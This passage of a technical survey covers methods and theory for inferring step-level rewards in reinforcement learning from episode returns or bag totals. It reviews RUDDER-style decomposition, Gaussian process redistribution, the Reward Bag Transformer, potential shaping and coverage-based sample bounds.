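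When they varied $K$ from 1 to 128, larger values generally did better, but going beyond 64 brought a clear gain only on HalfCheetah, whose episodes always run to full length. They also tried subtracting an estimate of the variance penalty, which minimises the full least-squares loss while still using short subsequences. This version did worse on most tasks than the one with the penalty. Many reward functions can fit the returns because there are far fewer returns than steps, and favouring similar rewards across an episode's steps seems to select more useful ones. Javanmard and colleagues likewise found that the penalty helps when labels are scarce.

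Randomized return decomposition beat the other methods on three of four Atari games. Uniform redistribution won on the fourth, *RoadRunner*, perhaps because it doesn't have to train a reward network to interpret images.

The MuJoCo tasks probably suit methods biased toward even rewards. A robot that runs steadily earns about the same reward at every step, so dividing its return equally is nearly correct. A task in which a few steps earn almost all of the return would be a harder test for them.

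In these tasks the simulator computes the hidden rewards, so researchers can also check the learned step rewards against them directly. Ren and colleagues plotted learned rewards against the distance moved in each of 1,000 steps and found a high correlation. This is encouraging, but speed varies between episodes as well as within them, so a model could get part of this correlation by recognising fast episodes without identifying their fastest steps.

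### Cutting the episode into pieces

Adding up separate step rewards ignores the order of the steps, while predicting the return of the whole episode does nothing to divide it. Lin and colleagues look for a middle way with a recurrent network $G$ that scores stretches of an episode. They cut each episode at a random point and train $G$ so that the scores of the two parts add up to the return. For a four-step episode with return 1, the possible cuts give

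$$G(1) + G(2,3,4) = 1, \quad G(1,2) + G(3,4) = 1, \quad G(1,2,3) + G(4) = 1.$$

The score of a stretch can reflect a combination of steps, such as picking up a parcel and later delivering it, because it doesn't have to be a sum over the steps. Much as in RUDDER, each step's reward is then the gain in score from adding it to the steps before it, so step 3 gets $G(1,2,3) - G(1,2)$.

This gain depends on everything that came before, so a second network learns its average for each state and action. Lin and colleagues prove that if the two scores always add up to the return, the resulting action values differ from the true ones only by an offset that depends on the state. This holds because the score of the earlier steps is already fixed when the agent chooses its next action. Agents did worse without the second network on all four tasks where this was tested.

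On seven MuJoCo tasks with five runs each, the method did better than RUDDER on every task. It learned faster than uniform redistribution and randomized return decomposition on most tasks, but was slightly behind both on HumanoidStandup.

Lin and colleagues also varied the number of cuts on four tasks. With no cuts, the network only predicts the whole return, and with a cut after every step, the method becomes full least squares. Both extremes did poorly, and one or five cuts worked best.

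### Modelling similar steps together

Least squares with a separate reward for each step also does not explicitly use the similarity between steps. Consecutive steps of a running robot, for example, tend to have similar rewards. *Reward Redistribution via Gaussian Process Likelihood Estimation* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) models this similarity with a *Gaussian process*, a probability model for an unknown function. A formula called the *kernel* specifies how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated. Here the inputs are steps and the values are their rewards. An earlier version, *Likelihood Reward Redistribution* (Xiao and Jiao, 2025), gave each step's reward its own probability distribution, without a kernel to connect the rewards of different steps.

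Xiao and Yu set each step's training target to the return minus the predicted rewards of all the other steps. If the return is 3 and the model predicts 0.5 for each of four steps, every target is 1.5, which is 1 above the prediction. The gap is the same for every step because it equals the return minus the predicted total.

Least squares corrects all four predictions equally, while the Gaussian process weights the corrections by the kernel. Suppose three of the steps are nearly identical, the fourth is unrelated to them, and the rewards and the noise both have variance 1. The three similar steps get a weight of $1/4$ each and the fourth gets $1/2$, so repeated evidence from similar steps counts for less. Xiao and Yu prove that with no correlation and no noise, the weights are equal and the method reduces to least squares.

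The kernel has less influence on the rewards than this suggests. A reward function that reproduces every return has no error, whatever the kernel is. The kernel can change how training proceeds and which episodes count most when the fit is imperfect, but the loss is the same for any two functions that fit perfectly. The variance penalty in randomized return decomposition does separate two such functions, because it is lower for the one with more even rewards.

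In five runs on each of four MuJoCo tasks, Xiao and Yu's method did better than uniform redistribution and randomized return decomposition, with the largest gain on HalfCheetah. They chose tasks that suit a model of correlated rewards, so the results may not extend to other MuJoCo tasks. No kernel was best on every task, and the one they used in the main comparison was the worst of three on Walker2d. The amount of computation also grows with the cube of the episode length, so going from 100 steps to 1,000 multiplies it by 1,000.

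*Unobserved Is Not Equal to Non-Existent* used Gaussian processes in 2019 to infer immediate rewards from delayed ones, although Xiao and Yu later described their own work as the first to use them for reward redistribution. On seven of the 2019 paper's nine games, agents trained on the inferred rewards did at least as well as agents trained on the true immediate rewards, and significantly better than agents trained on only the delayed ones.

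## Reward learning that treats episodes as bags (2022 to 2026)

Least-squares decomposition gives a step the same reward wherever it occurs in an episode. A gymnastics judge, however, gives credit for a landing only if it completes a somersault. Early and colleagues, who treated episodes as bags in 2022, therefore designed reward models that also take earlier steps into account.

### Rewards that depend on a memory

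Let $m_h$ be a hidden state that sums up the episode so far. Each step updates it, and the step's reward may depend on it:

$$m_h = \delta(m_{h-1}, s_h, a_h), \qquad \min_{\hat r,\,\delta,\,m_0}\; \sum_{\text{episodes}} \left(R - \sum_{h=1}^{H} \hat r(s_h, a_h, m_h)\right)^2.$$

Training has to find the reward function $\hat r$, the update rule $\delta$ and the starting value $m_0$ from the returns alone. If an agent can earn treasure only after picking up a key, $m_h$ needs to record only whether the agent has the key. The hidden state can also describe the person who rates the episode, such as a mood that depends on what they have already watched. But the hidden state must not affect what happens next in the environment, so a key that also opened a door would break this assumption.

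Early and colleagues compared four designs:

- *Separate steps.* A network without memory scores each step, and the scores add up to the return.
- *Return only.* A recurrent network reads the episode and predicts the return from its final memory. This is an embedding-space model, so it has no step rewards of its own. After training, the researchers took the differences between its predictions after consecutive steps, the same formula as in RUDDER.
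- *Step rewards.* A recurrent network outputs a reward from its memory after every step, and these rewards add up to the return.
- *Step rewards with a skip connection.* The features of the current step also go directly to the layers that output the reward, so the memory has to carry only information about the past.

They tested the designs on five simulated tasks in which the recorded state leaves out something that affects the reward:

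| Task | Reward | What the memory must track |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | −1 for each step in the treasure zone up to step 50, +1 afterwards | the time |
| Moving | +1 for each step in a treasure zone that moves left and right | the zone's position and direction |
| Key | +1 for each step in the treasure zone after collecting a key | whether the agent has the key |
| Charger | the charge level, from 0 to 1, for each step in the treasure zone | time spent charging |
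| Lunar Lander (modified) | mainly for standing on a landing pad for 50 steps, then taking off and hovering | time spent on the pad |

The first four tasks have episodes of 100 steps, and the recorded state is just the agent's position. For each, the researchers generated 5,000 episodes of random movement, discarding some so that no kind of outcome dominated. Lunar Lander has episodes of up to 500 steps. Random actions rarely succeed there, so its 9,762 episodes came from agents trained on the true rewards. A program called an oracle computed all the returns.

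### Good returns and bad step rewards

The table gives the mean squared error on new episodes, first for returns and then for the rewards of single steps:

| Design | Timer | Moving | Key | Charger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate steps | 130.8 / 0.217 | 22.2 / 0.068 | 7.76 / 0.011 | 7.78 / 0.025 |
| Return only | 3.2 / 101.8 | 13.0 / 3.033 | 0.36 / 0.010 | 0.69 / 0.037 |
| Step rewards | 7.3 / 0.263 | 11.1 / 0.069 | 0.49 / 0.002 | 0.63 / 0.005 |
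| Step rewards with a skip connection | 0.6 / 0.073 | 5.3 / 0.026 | 0.39 / 0.001 | 0.13 / 0.001 |

The return-only model predicts Timer returns about 40 times better than the model without memory, but its step rewards are useless. The true rewards are −1, 0 or 1, so predicting 0 for every step would give an error of at most 1, while this model's error is 101.8. The error varied greatly between the ten training runs, so a few bad runs may account for much of it. On Lunar Lander, the same design had the lowest return error of the four models, but its step error was 16 times that of the skip-connection model.

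These failures are possible because training constrains only the prediction after the last step. In a four-step episode with rewards 1, 0, 0 and 1, a network might predict 7, −3, 4 and 2 after the four steps. The last prediction matches the return of 2, but the differences give step rewards of 7, −10, 7 and −2. RUDDER reduces this problem by also training the predictions at earlier steps.

Step rewards can also be wrong when they are part of the training. On Timer, the recurrent model without a skip connection has a return error 18 times lower than that of the model without memory, but its step rewards are no better.

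The Lunar Lander figures also leave out half of the trained models. Many runs got stuck with a high return error, and the stuck models tended to predict more negative rewards, offset by positive rewards that were too large. Early and colleagues knew that the true rewards were never negative, so they changed the networks to favour positive outputs. This helped in some runs but not all, and they reported the five models out of ten with the lowest step error. Someone who had only returns could not have ranked the models this way, although they could have seen that most of the discarded models had high return errors. As one remedy, Early and colleagues suggest penalising the variance of the predicted rewards, as randomized return decomposition does.

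### Agents and noisy labels

The researchers then trained agents on the rewards from each of the three recurrent designs, and also gave them that model's memory. The skip-connection model produced the best agents overall. On Lunar Lander, agents learned to land and stay on the pad with all three designs, but took much longer with the return-only model. Agents could still learn from that model's erratic rewards, which add up to an accurate return.

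Only agents with the skip-connection model reliably learned to take off again and hover. That model's average step error on this task was only 2% lower than that of the model without memory, and about 20% lower than that of the recurrent model without a skip connection, whose agents almost never hovered. An average over hundreds of steps can hide errors on the few steps from which the agent learns something new.

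To imitate careless raters, Early and colleagues swapped returns between randomly chosen episodes on the first four tasks. The skip-connection model usually remained the most accurate. At least 30% of the labels had to be wrong before it did as badly as the memoryless model did with correct labels, except for the step rewards on Timer.

### One reward per segment

*Reinforcement Learning from Bagged Reward* (Tang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) studies episodes made up of several consecutive bags of steps, each with its own reward. The environment sets where each bag begins and ends, and the bag's reward can be any function of its steps. Special cases include ordinary reinforcement learning, where every bag is a single step, and learning from returns, where one bag covers the whole episode.

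They prove that the best policies stay the best if the redistributed rewards in each bag add up to the bag's reward. This is RUDDER's condition applied to each bag separately.

The theorem treats the result as a *Markov decision process*, the standard model of reinforcement learning, in which a reward depends only on the current state and action. Such a redistribution exists if the bag's reward is a sum of ordinary step rewards, but may not exist otherwise. Suppose an agent can pick up a coin in each of two steps, and the bag's reward is the square of the number of coins. One coin earns 1 and two coins earn 4, so no fixed reward per coin gives both totals. A step's share could instead depend on the rest of the bag, but the reward for the first coin would then depend on an action the agent has not yet taken.

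Their reward model does let a step's share depend on other steps. The *Reward Bag Transformer* first reads the steps in order with a transformer, the type of network used in language models, and turns each step into a vector that also reflects the steps before it. A second layer uses *bidirectional attention*, which combines information from earlier and later steps. It computes a value $v_j$ for every step $j$ and makes each reward a weighted average of these values:

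$$\hat r_h = \sum_j w_{hj} v_j, \qquad \sum_j w_{hj} = 1.$$

If all of a step's weight is on itself, its reward is its own value. If the weights are all equal, every step gets the same reward, as in uniform redistribution. Training minimises the squared difference between each bag's reward and the sum of its predicted step rewards, plus the error in predicting the next state. After each new episode, the method updates the model, recalculates the rewards of the stored steps and trains the agent on them.

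Jang and Kwon's work on pooling gives a reason to avoid this kind of mixing, which can make a step's score reflect its neighbours. In Tang and colleagues' main experiments, the hidden rewards did not depend on other steps in the bag, so a model that scores each step separately could have represented them. Yet agents did clearly worse without the bidirectional layer, especially on Ant and HalfCheetah. Averaging over steps may help in the same way as a variance penalty, by favouring even rewards, but Tang and colleagues did not test this explanation.

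### What longer segments cost

Tang and colleagues used ten simulated movement tasks with episodes of up to 1,000 steps. They hid the step rewards and revealed only their sum over bags of 5, 25, 50, 100, 200 or 500 steps, or over the whole episode. Every agent trained for a million steps, so it received about 200,000 rewards with bags of 5 and about 2,000 with bags of 500.

Without redistribution, the learning algorithm SAC did worse as the bags grew. The Reward Bag Transformer did best on every task at every length, and with short bags its agents nearly matched agents that saw every step's reward. In a further test the bag length varied within a range. The table gives the average final return over three runs, first with bags of 25 to 200 steps and then with bags of 100 to 500:

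| Task | Uniform redistribution | Randomized return decomposition | Reward Bag Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 269 / 215 | 2,662 / 2,601 | 5,360 / 4,898 |
| HalfCheetah | 10,480 / 5,944 | 10,383 / 8,591 | 11,074 / 10,881 |
| Hopper | 3,275 / 3,016 | 2,509 / 3,090 | 3,433 / 3,448 |
| Walker2d | 3,840 / 3,398 | 3,999 / 4,221 | 5,198 / 4,979 |

The effect of longer bags depends heavily on the method. On HalfCheetah, they reduced the return of uniform redistribution by 43%, but that of the transformer by only 2%. Randomized return decomposition improved on two tasks, though with three runs this may be chance.

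This fits the theory of Du and colleagues, in which the number of segments hardly matters if each segment's label is the sum of its rewards. Their algorithms estimate a reward for every state and action and then compute a plan, so it doesn't matter how late the reward arrives. SAC, however, has to pass a late reward back through the preceding steps. The theory covers only a finite set of states, but the simulated robots move continuously. The robots' rewards are also fairly even, which makes a long bag's total reward easier to divide among its steps.

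Tang and colleagues also let bags overlap or leave gaps between them. Their theorem doesn't cover this case, because a step in two bags counts twice and a step in a gap doesn't count at all. The transformer's returns on the four tasks in the table stayed close to those with adjoining bags. In other tests, the bag's reward was the square of the summed step rewards, or an average that gave the highest rewards the most weight. The transformer still did better than the other methods on most tasks. However, training it took 22 hours, compared with one hour for uniform redistribution, mostly because it repeatedly recalculates stored rewards.

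There is much less evidence about the step rewards. On Ant, the squared error of the bag totals, divided by the square of the bag size $k$, was about 0.000016 for bags of 5 and 0.000006 to 0.000008 for all longer bags. Tang and colleagues treat this as a fair per-instance comparison, but it measures the error in a bag's average reward, where errors on single steps can cancel. Giving every step its bag's mean reward would make this error zero. Their only direct comparison with the true step rewards is a graph of one Hopper episode with bags of 100. The predicted rewards rise and fall with the true ones and peak when the robot is on the ground, ready to leap. This is encouraging, but one episode can't show how accuracy changes with bag length.

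### Human raters and written solutions

Programs supplied all the labels in both studies. Early and colleagues list three ways in which human labels would differ. People find it easier to rank episodes or call them good or bad than to give a number, they can rate only a small share of the episodes, and they make mistakes. Of these differences, the experiments covered only random mistakes.

Human errors often follow a pattern, such as the *peak-end rule*, under which people judge an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end. A rater who followed this rule strictly would give the same score to episodes with step values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 0, 0, 0, 1. A reward model with a memory could learn this bias by keeping track of the highest value so far. Early and colleagues leave open whether an agent should exploit it, by aiming for one very good moment and a strong finish, or try to do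 well throughout.

A similar question arises with thumbs-up ratings. Liu and colleagues note that earlier work trained agents to maximise the chance of a positive rating, while they infer the rewards behind the ratings and maximise the total. These goals can conflict. If the chance of a thumbs up is $1/(1+e^{-R})$, where $R$ is the episode's total reward, a guaranteed total of 2 gets a thumbs up 88% of the time. An even gamble between totals of 0 and 5 gets one only 75% of the time, although its average total is higher. An agent that maximises the chance of a thumbs up may also need to consider how much reward it has already collected.

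Neither Early and colleagues nor Tang and colleagues tested language models. Their longest episodes have 1,000 steps, each described by a limited set of measurements such as positions and speeds, while a step in a written solution is a passage of text. A memory would also help less with written solutions, because each prefix already contains all the earlier steps. The weakness of the return-only model is more relevant to them. In preliminary tests by Jia and colleagues, a model that took the maximum over prefixes soon gave meaningful scores only to the last prefix.

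Unlike the simulated steps in these two studies, reasoning steps have no formula for their true rewards. The equivalent test would therefore train a model on final verdicts and compare its step scores with expert grades. Neither study included that test, and the return-only model's results on Lunar Lander show why accurate predictions of the verdicts could not replace it.

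## What episode totals reveal about single steps (2022 to 2025)

Early and colleagues' return-only model predicted returns well but step rewards badly. Better training can fix some errors of this kind, but others would remain even with unlimited data, because different step rewards can add up to the same return in every episode.

Suppose every episode takes two steps, from a start state through A or B to the end. The table shows the true rewards and two alternatives that move reward from the step into A to the step out of it:

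| Path | Return | True rewards | One unit moved | Three units moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through A | 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 2 | −1, 4 |
| Through B | 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |

Under the true rewards, the step into A is the better of the two steps on its path. After a move of one unit it is the worse one, and after a move of three it is harmful. The returns are the same in all three cases, so they can't show which is right, but they do show that the agent should go through A.

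More varied episodes don't help separate the reward for entering A from the reward for leaving it. Suppose there are three ways in and three ways out, and the data contain all nine routes. Adding 1 to the reward of every way in and subtracting 1 from the reward of every way out leaves all nine totals unchanged. We can still tell from the totals which way in and which way out are best. Random bags avoid this problem because an instance can appear in a bag without any particular other instance, whereas an episode that enters A must also leave it.

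### Potential shaping

The general form of this ambiguity is *potential shaping*, which Ng, Harada and Russell introduced in 1999. A function $\Phi$, the potential, gives every state a number, and each step's reward changes by the difference between the potentials of the next state and the current one:

$$r'_h = r_h + \Phi(s_{h+1}) - \Phi(s_h).$$

When the rewards of an episode are added up, every potential between the start and the end appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Therefore

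$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r'_h = R + \Phi(s_{H+1}) - \Phi(s_1),$$

where $s_{H+1}$ is the end state. If the potential is zero at the start and the end, no return changes. Moving one unit in the example corresponds to $\Phi(A) = -1$.

RUDDER uses the same cancellation by design, with the predicted return as the potential. *What Makes a Social Agent's Interactions Effective?* (2026) does the same for conversational agents trained on a final outcome.

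Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that returns leave essentially no other ambiguity. Two reward functions give the same return to every possible episode exactly when they differ by potential shaping with a potential of zero at the start, apart from arbitrary differences on steps that no episode can reach. (They work with discounted rewards, which puts a discount factor in front of $\Phi(s_{h+1})$.)

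Suppose two reward functions give every episode the same undiscounted return, and the second gives one way of reaching a state $s$ 5 more than the first does. Every continuation from $s$ must then get 5 less. Any other way of reaching $s$ can precede the same continuations, so it must also get 5 more. The difference therefore depends only on $s$, and it is the potential $\Phi(s)$. A step from $s$ to a state with potential 7 must get $7 - 5 = 2$ more, which is the shaping formula.

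Shaping lowers the value of every action in state $s$ by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action and the best policy stay the same. The data can't determine whether a particular step earned its reward. *The Critical Horizon* makes the related point that, under outcome supervision, any test of a step's correctness has to rely on how the step changes the distribution of outcomes. Crediting the step into A instead of the step out of A doesn't change that distribution.

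The exception for unreachable steps matters if the environment changes. If the agent later gets the option to stop at A, its total would be 2 under the true rewards but −1 under the rewards in the last column of the table. The old returns are consistent with both sets of rewards.

### Scores and comparisons that reveal more

Scores for parts of episodes remove the ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues show that the returns of all possible fragments determine the reward of every possible step. In the example, a score for the episode up to A is enough to determine how the path's return of 3 is split between its steps.

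Raters often compare two episodes instead of scoring them. In the usual model, a rater prefers an episode with return $R_2$ to one with return $R_1$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(R_2-R_1)}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. Skalse and colleagues prove that the exact probabilities for all pairs of whole episodes determine the rewards almost as well as returns do. The only extra ambiguity is a constant added to every return.

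Raters who never make mistakes reveal less about returns than raters who sometimes do. With $\beta = 1$, a rater prefers the better episode 73% of the time if the returns differ by 1 and 95% of the time if they differ by 3. A perfect rater prefers it every time in both cases, so the size of the difference can't be inferred from the choices. The size can matter when actions have random results. Knowing only that 5 is better than 2, and 2 better than 0, doesn't settle whether a certain 2 is better than an even gamble between 5 and 0. This advantage of noisy raters depends on unlimited data and on mistakes that follow the formula.

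### From totals to the value of a new policy

Skalse and colleagues assume exact returns for every possible episode, but a real data set contains a limited number of episodes, all from one policy. In *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, Jia, Rakhlin and Xie asked how well rewards learned from such data predict the return of a different policy.

They assume $n$ independent episodes from a policy $\mu$, each with its exact return, which lies between 0 and 1. The learner has a finite class $\mathcal{R}$ of candidate reward functions that includes the true one. It chooses the candidate $\hat r$ that best fits the returns by least squares, as in return decomposition.

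This fit is good on $\mu$'s episodes, but a new policy $\pi$ produces other episodes. The obvious way to measure the change is the *trajectory coverage coefficient*, the largest ratio between the probabilities of a whole episode under the two policies:

$$C_{\text{traj}}(\pi) = \sup_{\tau} \frac{\Pr_\pi(\tau)}{\Pr_\mu(\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ stands for an episode. The coverage coefficient $C(\pi)$ compares the policies at single steps instead. It is never larger than $C_{\text{traj}}(\pi)$, and often much smaller. Suppose an agent passes through 20 states in a fixed order and chooses between two actions in each. The old policy chooses at random and the new one always takes the first action. Each action of the new policy is then twice as likely as before, so $C(\pi) = 2$. The new policy's only episode had a probability of $1/2^{20}$ under the old policy, so $C_{\text{traj}}(\pi)$ is about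 a million.

Their Theorem 1 needs only the smaller coefficient. Let $J(\pi)$ be the true expected return of $\pi$ and $\hat J(\pi)$ its expected return under the learned rewards. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy satisfies

$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \le c\, H^{3/2} \sqrt{\frac{C(\pi)\,\ln(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}},$$

where $c$ is a constant and $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidates. Doubling the length of the episodes multiplies the number needed for a given accuracy by eight, if $C(\pi)$ stays the same.

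With this theorem, ordinary algorithms can work with episode totals. The learner fits $\hat r$ on half of the episodes, uses it to fill in the missing step rewards on the other half, and runs any offline method that needs step rewards. This requires data with good coverage of every policy the method might return. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also give a *pessimistic* method, which evaluates each policy under the least favourable model that still fits the data and needs good coverage of only the best policy.

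### Why opposite errors cannot hide

Let $f(s,a) = \hat r(s,a) - r(s,a)$ be the error in a step's learned reward, and let $F$ be the sum of these errors over an episode. Least squares makes $F$ small on the old policy's episodes. But a large positive error early in an episode could cancel a large negative one later, and a new policy might combine steps so that the errors no longer cancel. The Change of Trajectory Measure Lemma limits this danger:

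$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[F^2] \le c'\, H^3\, C(\pi)\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[F^2].$$

The proof relies on the *Markov property*, which means that, given the current state, what happens next does not depend on how the agent got there. Suppose there are two equally common ways into a state, with total errors of +1 and −1, and two equally common ways out, also with errors of +1 and −1. The way out is independent of the way in, so the four combinations are equally likely and have total errors of 2, 0, 0 and −2. Half the episodes through this state therefore have a large total error, which can be detected from the returns.

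A small total error therefore forces all common ways into a state to have nearly the same error, say $g$, and all common ways out to have an error near $-g$. This $g$ acts as a potential. Errors can hide from the totals only by imitating potential shaping, and they then nearly cancel on every route through well-covered steps, including routes that the old policy never took. (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie do not describe their proof in terms of shaping, but the correspondence is close.)

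The factor $H^3$ comes from two places. A step is bad if its error deviates from this pattern by more than a tolerance proportional to $\eta$. Bad steps often produce a large total error, so the old policy rarely takes them. The new policy takes them at most $C(\pi)$ times as often. Adding up the probability of a bad step over all $H$ steps gives one factor of $H$.

In an episode without bad steps, the remaining error is at most $5\eta$ per step, or $5H\eta$ in total. The proof compares this total with errors of size $\eta/3$ under the old policy, a ratio of $15H$. Squaring that ratio gives the other factor, $H^2$, up to a constant.

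The proof's constants are large ($c' = 7{,}425$), so in the example with two actions per state, the new bound is weaker than the simple one with $C_{\text{traj}}$ until episodes reach 29 steps. At 50 steps it is about 600,000 times stronger. The theorem shows that the number of episodes needed does not have to grow exponentially with their length, but it is not useful for deciding how many to collect.

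Ren and Xie later found the best possible dependence on episode length $H$. They assume each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so returns can reach $H$. Converted to this scale, the result of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie requires about $H^5C/\varepsilon^2$ episodes for an error of $\varepsilon$, where $C$ is the coverage coefficient of the best policy. Ren and Xie's pessimistic method needs about $H^4C/\varepsilon^2$, and they prove that some problems with $C \le 2$ require on the order of $H^4/\varepsilon^2$.

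### Where the guarantees stop

Theorem 1 requires the true reward function to be among the candidates. If it isn't, the candidate that fits the old totals best may rank policies wrongly. Proportion matching has the same weakness. *Optimistic Rates for Learning from Label Proportions* shows that it can prefer the worse of two classifiers when neither is perfect. The states must also record everything that affects later rewards. If a reward depends on a key that the state doesn't record, the ways into and out of a state are no longer independent, and errors can cancel unnoticed.

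The outcome must also be a sum. Ren and Xie consider a task in which one of two actions is right at each of $H$ steps, and an episode succeeds only if every action is right. Random behaviour succeeds once in $2^H$ episodes, or about once in a million for 20 steps. They prove that any method may need on the order of $2^H$ episodes, even though $C \le 2$. If the outcome were the number of right actions, ordinary regression could identify the right action at each step from far fewer episodes.

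To measure how much an aggregation rule hides, they compare two reward functions $r$ and $r'$ through the ratio

$$\frac{\sum_h \mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(r_h-r'_h)^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}_\mu\big[(Y_r - Y_{r'})^2\big]},$$

where $Y_r$ is the outcome that $r$ produces. The largest ratio over all pairs of candidates is $\kappa$, and the number of episodes that suffices to learn the step rewards themselves grows in proportion to it. When every step must succeed, $\kappa$ is at least $H2^{H-1}$. For the maximum it can be infinite, for instance if the last step of every episode always has the highest reward, so that all outcomes are equal.

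The ratio can also be infinite for sums. Two columns of the table for A and B have different step rewards but the same returns, so the denominator is zero. With such candidates, no amount of data can recover the step rewards, but a learner can still find the best policy.

Solutions written by a language model are difficult for a different reason. The state is usually the entire text so far, in which case two different beginnings never lead to the same state. The last state then contains the whole episode, and Jia, Rakhlin and Xie point out that $C(\pi)$ essentially becomes $C_{\text{traj}}(\pi)$, so their lemma gives no improvement.

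Potential shaping also becomes almost unlimited here, since $\Phi$ can take a separate value for every beginning of a solution. A solution's return can be split among its steps in any way, as long as solutions with the same beginning get the same rewards for it. Any information about single steps therefore has to come from the reward model's tendency to score similar steps alike. This follows from the shaping formula, but neither group of researchers discusses it. Ren and Xie mention weaker coverage conditions that depend on the candidate functions and might suit text better, but their theorems don't use them.

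An agent that collects its own data faces further problems. In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) construct two-step problems with $d$-dimensional rewards in which learning from totals requires a number of episodes exponential in $d$, while about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ are enough with step rewards. They also prove that, when returns lie between 0 and 1, about $C_{\text{cov}}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough to learn from totals, apart from the complexity of the function classes. Here $C_{\text{cov}}$ is the *coverability*, the smallest coverage coefficient that the best possible data distribution could achieve for all policies at once.

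Their method chooses the reward model and the value estimates together, favouring combinations with a high predicted return. Chen and colleagues show that fitting the reward model first and exploring afterwards can fail no matter how many episodes the agent runs, because a wrong model can keep the agent where it gathers no informative data.

### Advantages and action values as step rewards

Many methods don't try to recover the hidden rewards and instead score a step by what tends to follow it. Let $Q^\mu(s,a)$ be the action value under $\mu$, and let $V^\mu(s)$ be the expected return from $s$ if $\mu$ also chooses the current action. The *advantage* is the difference:

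$$A^\mu(s,a) = Q^\mu(s,a) - V^\mu(s).$$

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the advantages of any policy $\mu$, even a poor one, are valid step rewards for training. The reason is an identity that holds for every policy $\pi$:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H} A^\mu(s_h,a_h)\right] = J(\pi) - J(\mu).$$

Since $J(\mu)$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, the policy with the highest total advantage also has the highest return. Advantages are the true rewards after shaping with $\Phi = V^\mu$, averaged over the possible next states, and further shaping does not change them. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that shaping terms are exactly the rewards whose advantage is zero for every policy.

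Estimated advantages also work if they are accurate enough. If their root-mean-square error is $e$, the policy that is best under the estimates has a true return at most $2He\sqrt{C}$ below the optimum, where $C$ is the largest ratio between any policy's visit distribution and the distribution used to measure the error.

Action values don't have this property. In a counterexample from the same paper, an agent goes left or right and then chooses between two buttons. The buttons on the left pay 1 and 0, and those on the right pay 2/3 and 1/2. The policy $\mu$ goes left and would press the worse button on either side, so going left has an action value of 0 and going right has one of 1/2. The table shows what the agent can get on each side with the better button:

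| Choice | True return | Sum of action values | Sum of advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left, better button | 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 |
| Right, better button | 2/3 | 1/2 + 2/3 = 7/6 | 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3 |

An agent that maximises the sum of action values goes right and loses 1/3. The value of going right already includes the reward for pressing a button, so adding the value of the press counts a reward twice. Action values rank the actions within a single state just as advantages do, but they mislead an agent that adds them up across steps.

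An advantage shows whether a step improves on $\mu$'s usual choice if $\mu$ takes over afterwards, so it isn't a label for good steps either. Going right has an advantage of 1/2 and going left has an advantage of 0, although left is better for an agent that then presses the right button.

Estimating advantages usually requires running new episodes from chosen steps. These runs give scores for parts of episodes, which contain information that a fixed set of totals may lack.

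### Which results about bags apply to episodes

The theory of learning from label proportions often relies on assumptions that episodes violate. For example, the EasyLLP correction of Busa-Fekete and colleagues and the later centred losses both require instances to be independent.

Suppose the errors in an episode's $H$ step rewards each have mean 0 and variance 1. Squaring their sum and dividing by $H$ gives an estimate of the squared error per step. If the errors are independent, this estimate averages 1, which is correct. If they cancel, as shaping errors do, it is 0. If they are all equal, it averages $H$. In a ten-step episode, the estimate could therefore average anywhere from zero to ten times the true squared error.

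Random grouping ensures that every instance appears with the same mix of other instances on average. In an episode, the policy and the environment determine which steps appear together. In the earlier example, where the old policy usually followed A with C and B with D, episodes with A had an average return of 1.3 and those with B had 2.7, although A is worth 1 more than B. If A and B are equally common, the average reward per step is 1. The EasyLLP correction therefore subtracts 1 for the other step and credits A with 0.3 and B with 1.7.

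The overall rate is as easy to estimate for episodes as for bags, so it was not the problem in this example. But subtracting it works only if the rest of the bag is unrelated to the instance. The rate also describes the old policy, which training is meant to change.

The same change can also raise instance risk. With a coverage coefficient of 20, a mean squared step error of 0.01 under the old policy could be as high as 0.2 under the new one.

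The verdicts in the next table are inferences from what each proof uses, not published theorems about episodes:

| Result about bags | What the proof relies on | For episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Bounds on errors for whole bags (Sabato and Tishby, Yu and colleagues) | independent bags, with any dependence inside them | transfers to predicting outcomes under the old policy |
| Accurate labels in nearly pure bags (Yu and colleagues) | counting labels | transfers to the old policy's episodes |
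| Instance-level loss equals bag-level loss plus variance | algebra | transfers |
| Hardness of fitting linear classifiers to pairs (Saket) | an unfavourable choice of pairs | transfers to two-step episodes with rewards of 0 or 1 |
| One bag label is worth about one instance label | independent instances in random bags | only suggestive |
| Unbiased losses for instance risk | independent instances | fails in general |
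| Reduction to one-sided noise (Blum and Kalai) | the same noise rate for every negative instance | fails in general |

Busa-Fekete and colleagues found in 2025 that one bag label is worth about one instance label, and something similar may hold in reinforcement learning. Ren and Xie's worst case takes about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ episodes with one label each. For data with step rewards, they cite a lower bound of $H^3/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. Each of these has $H$ labels, so the bound is also $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ labels.

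This may be a coincidence, because the two episode figures come from different worst cases. Ren and Xie also allow the noise in a return to be as large as $H$, while independent noise in each step's reward would typically add up to only about $\sqrt{H}$.

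## Step scores from verifiers trained on final answers (2021 to 2026)

The theory of learning from episode totals is of little use for written solutions, because its coverage conditions rarely hold for text. Researchers have still trained language models on final answers, and several groups have compared the resulting step scores with human labels.

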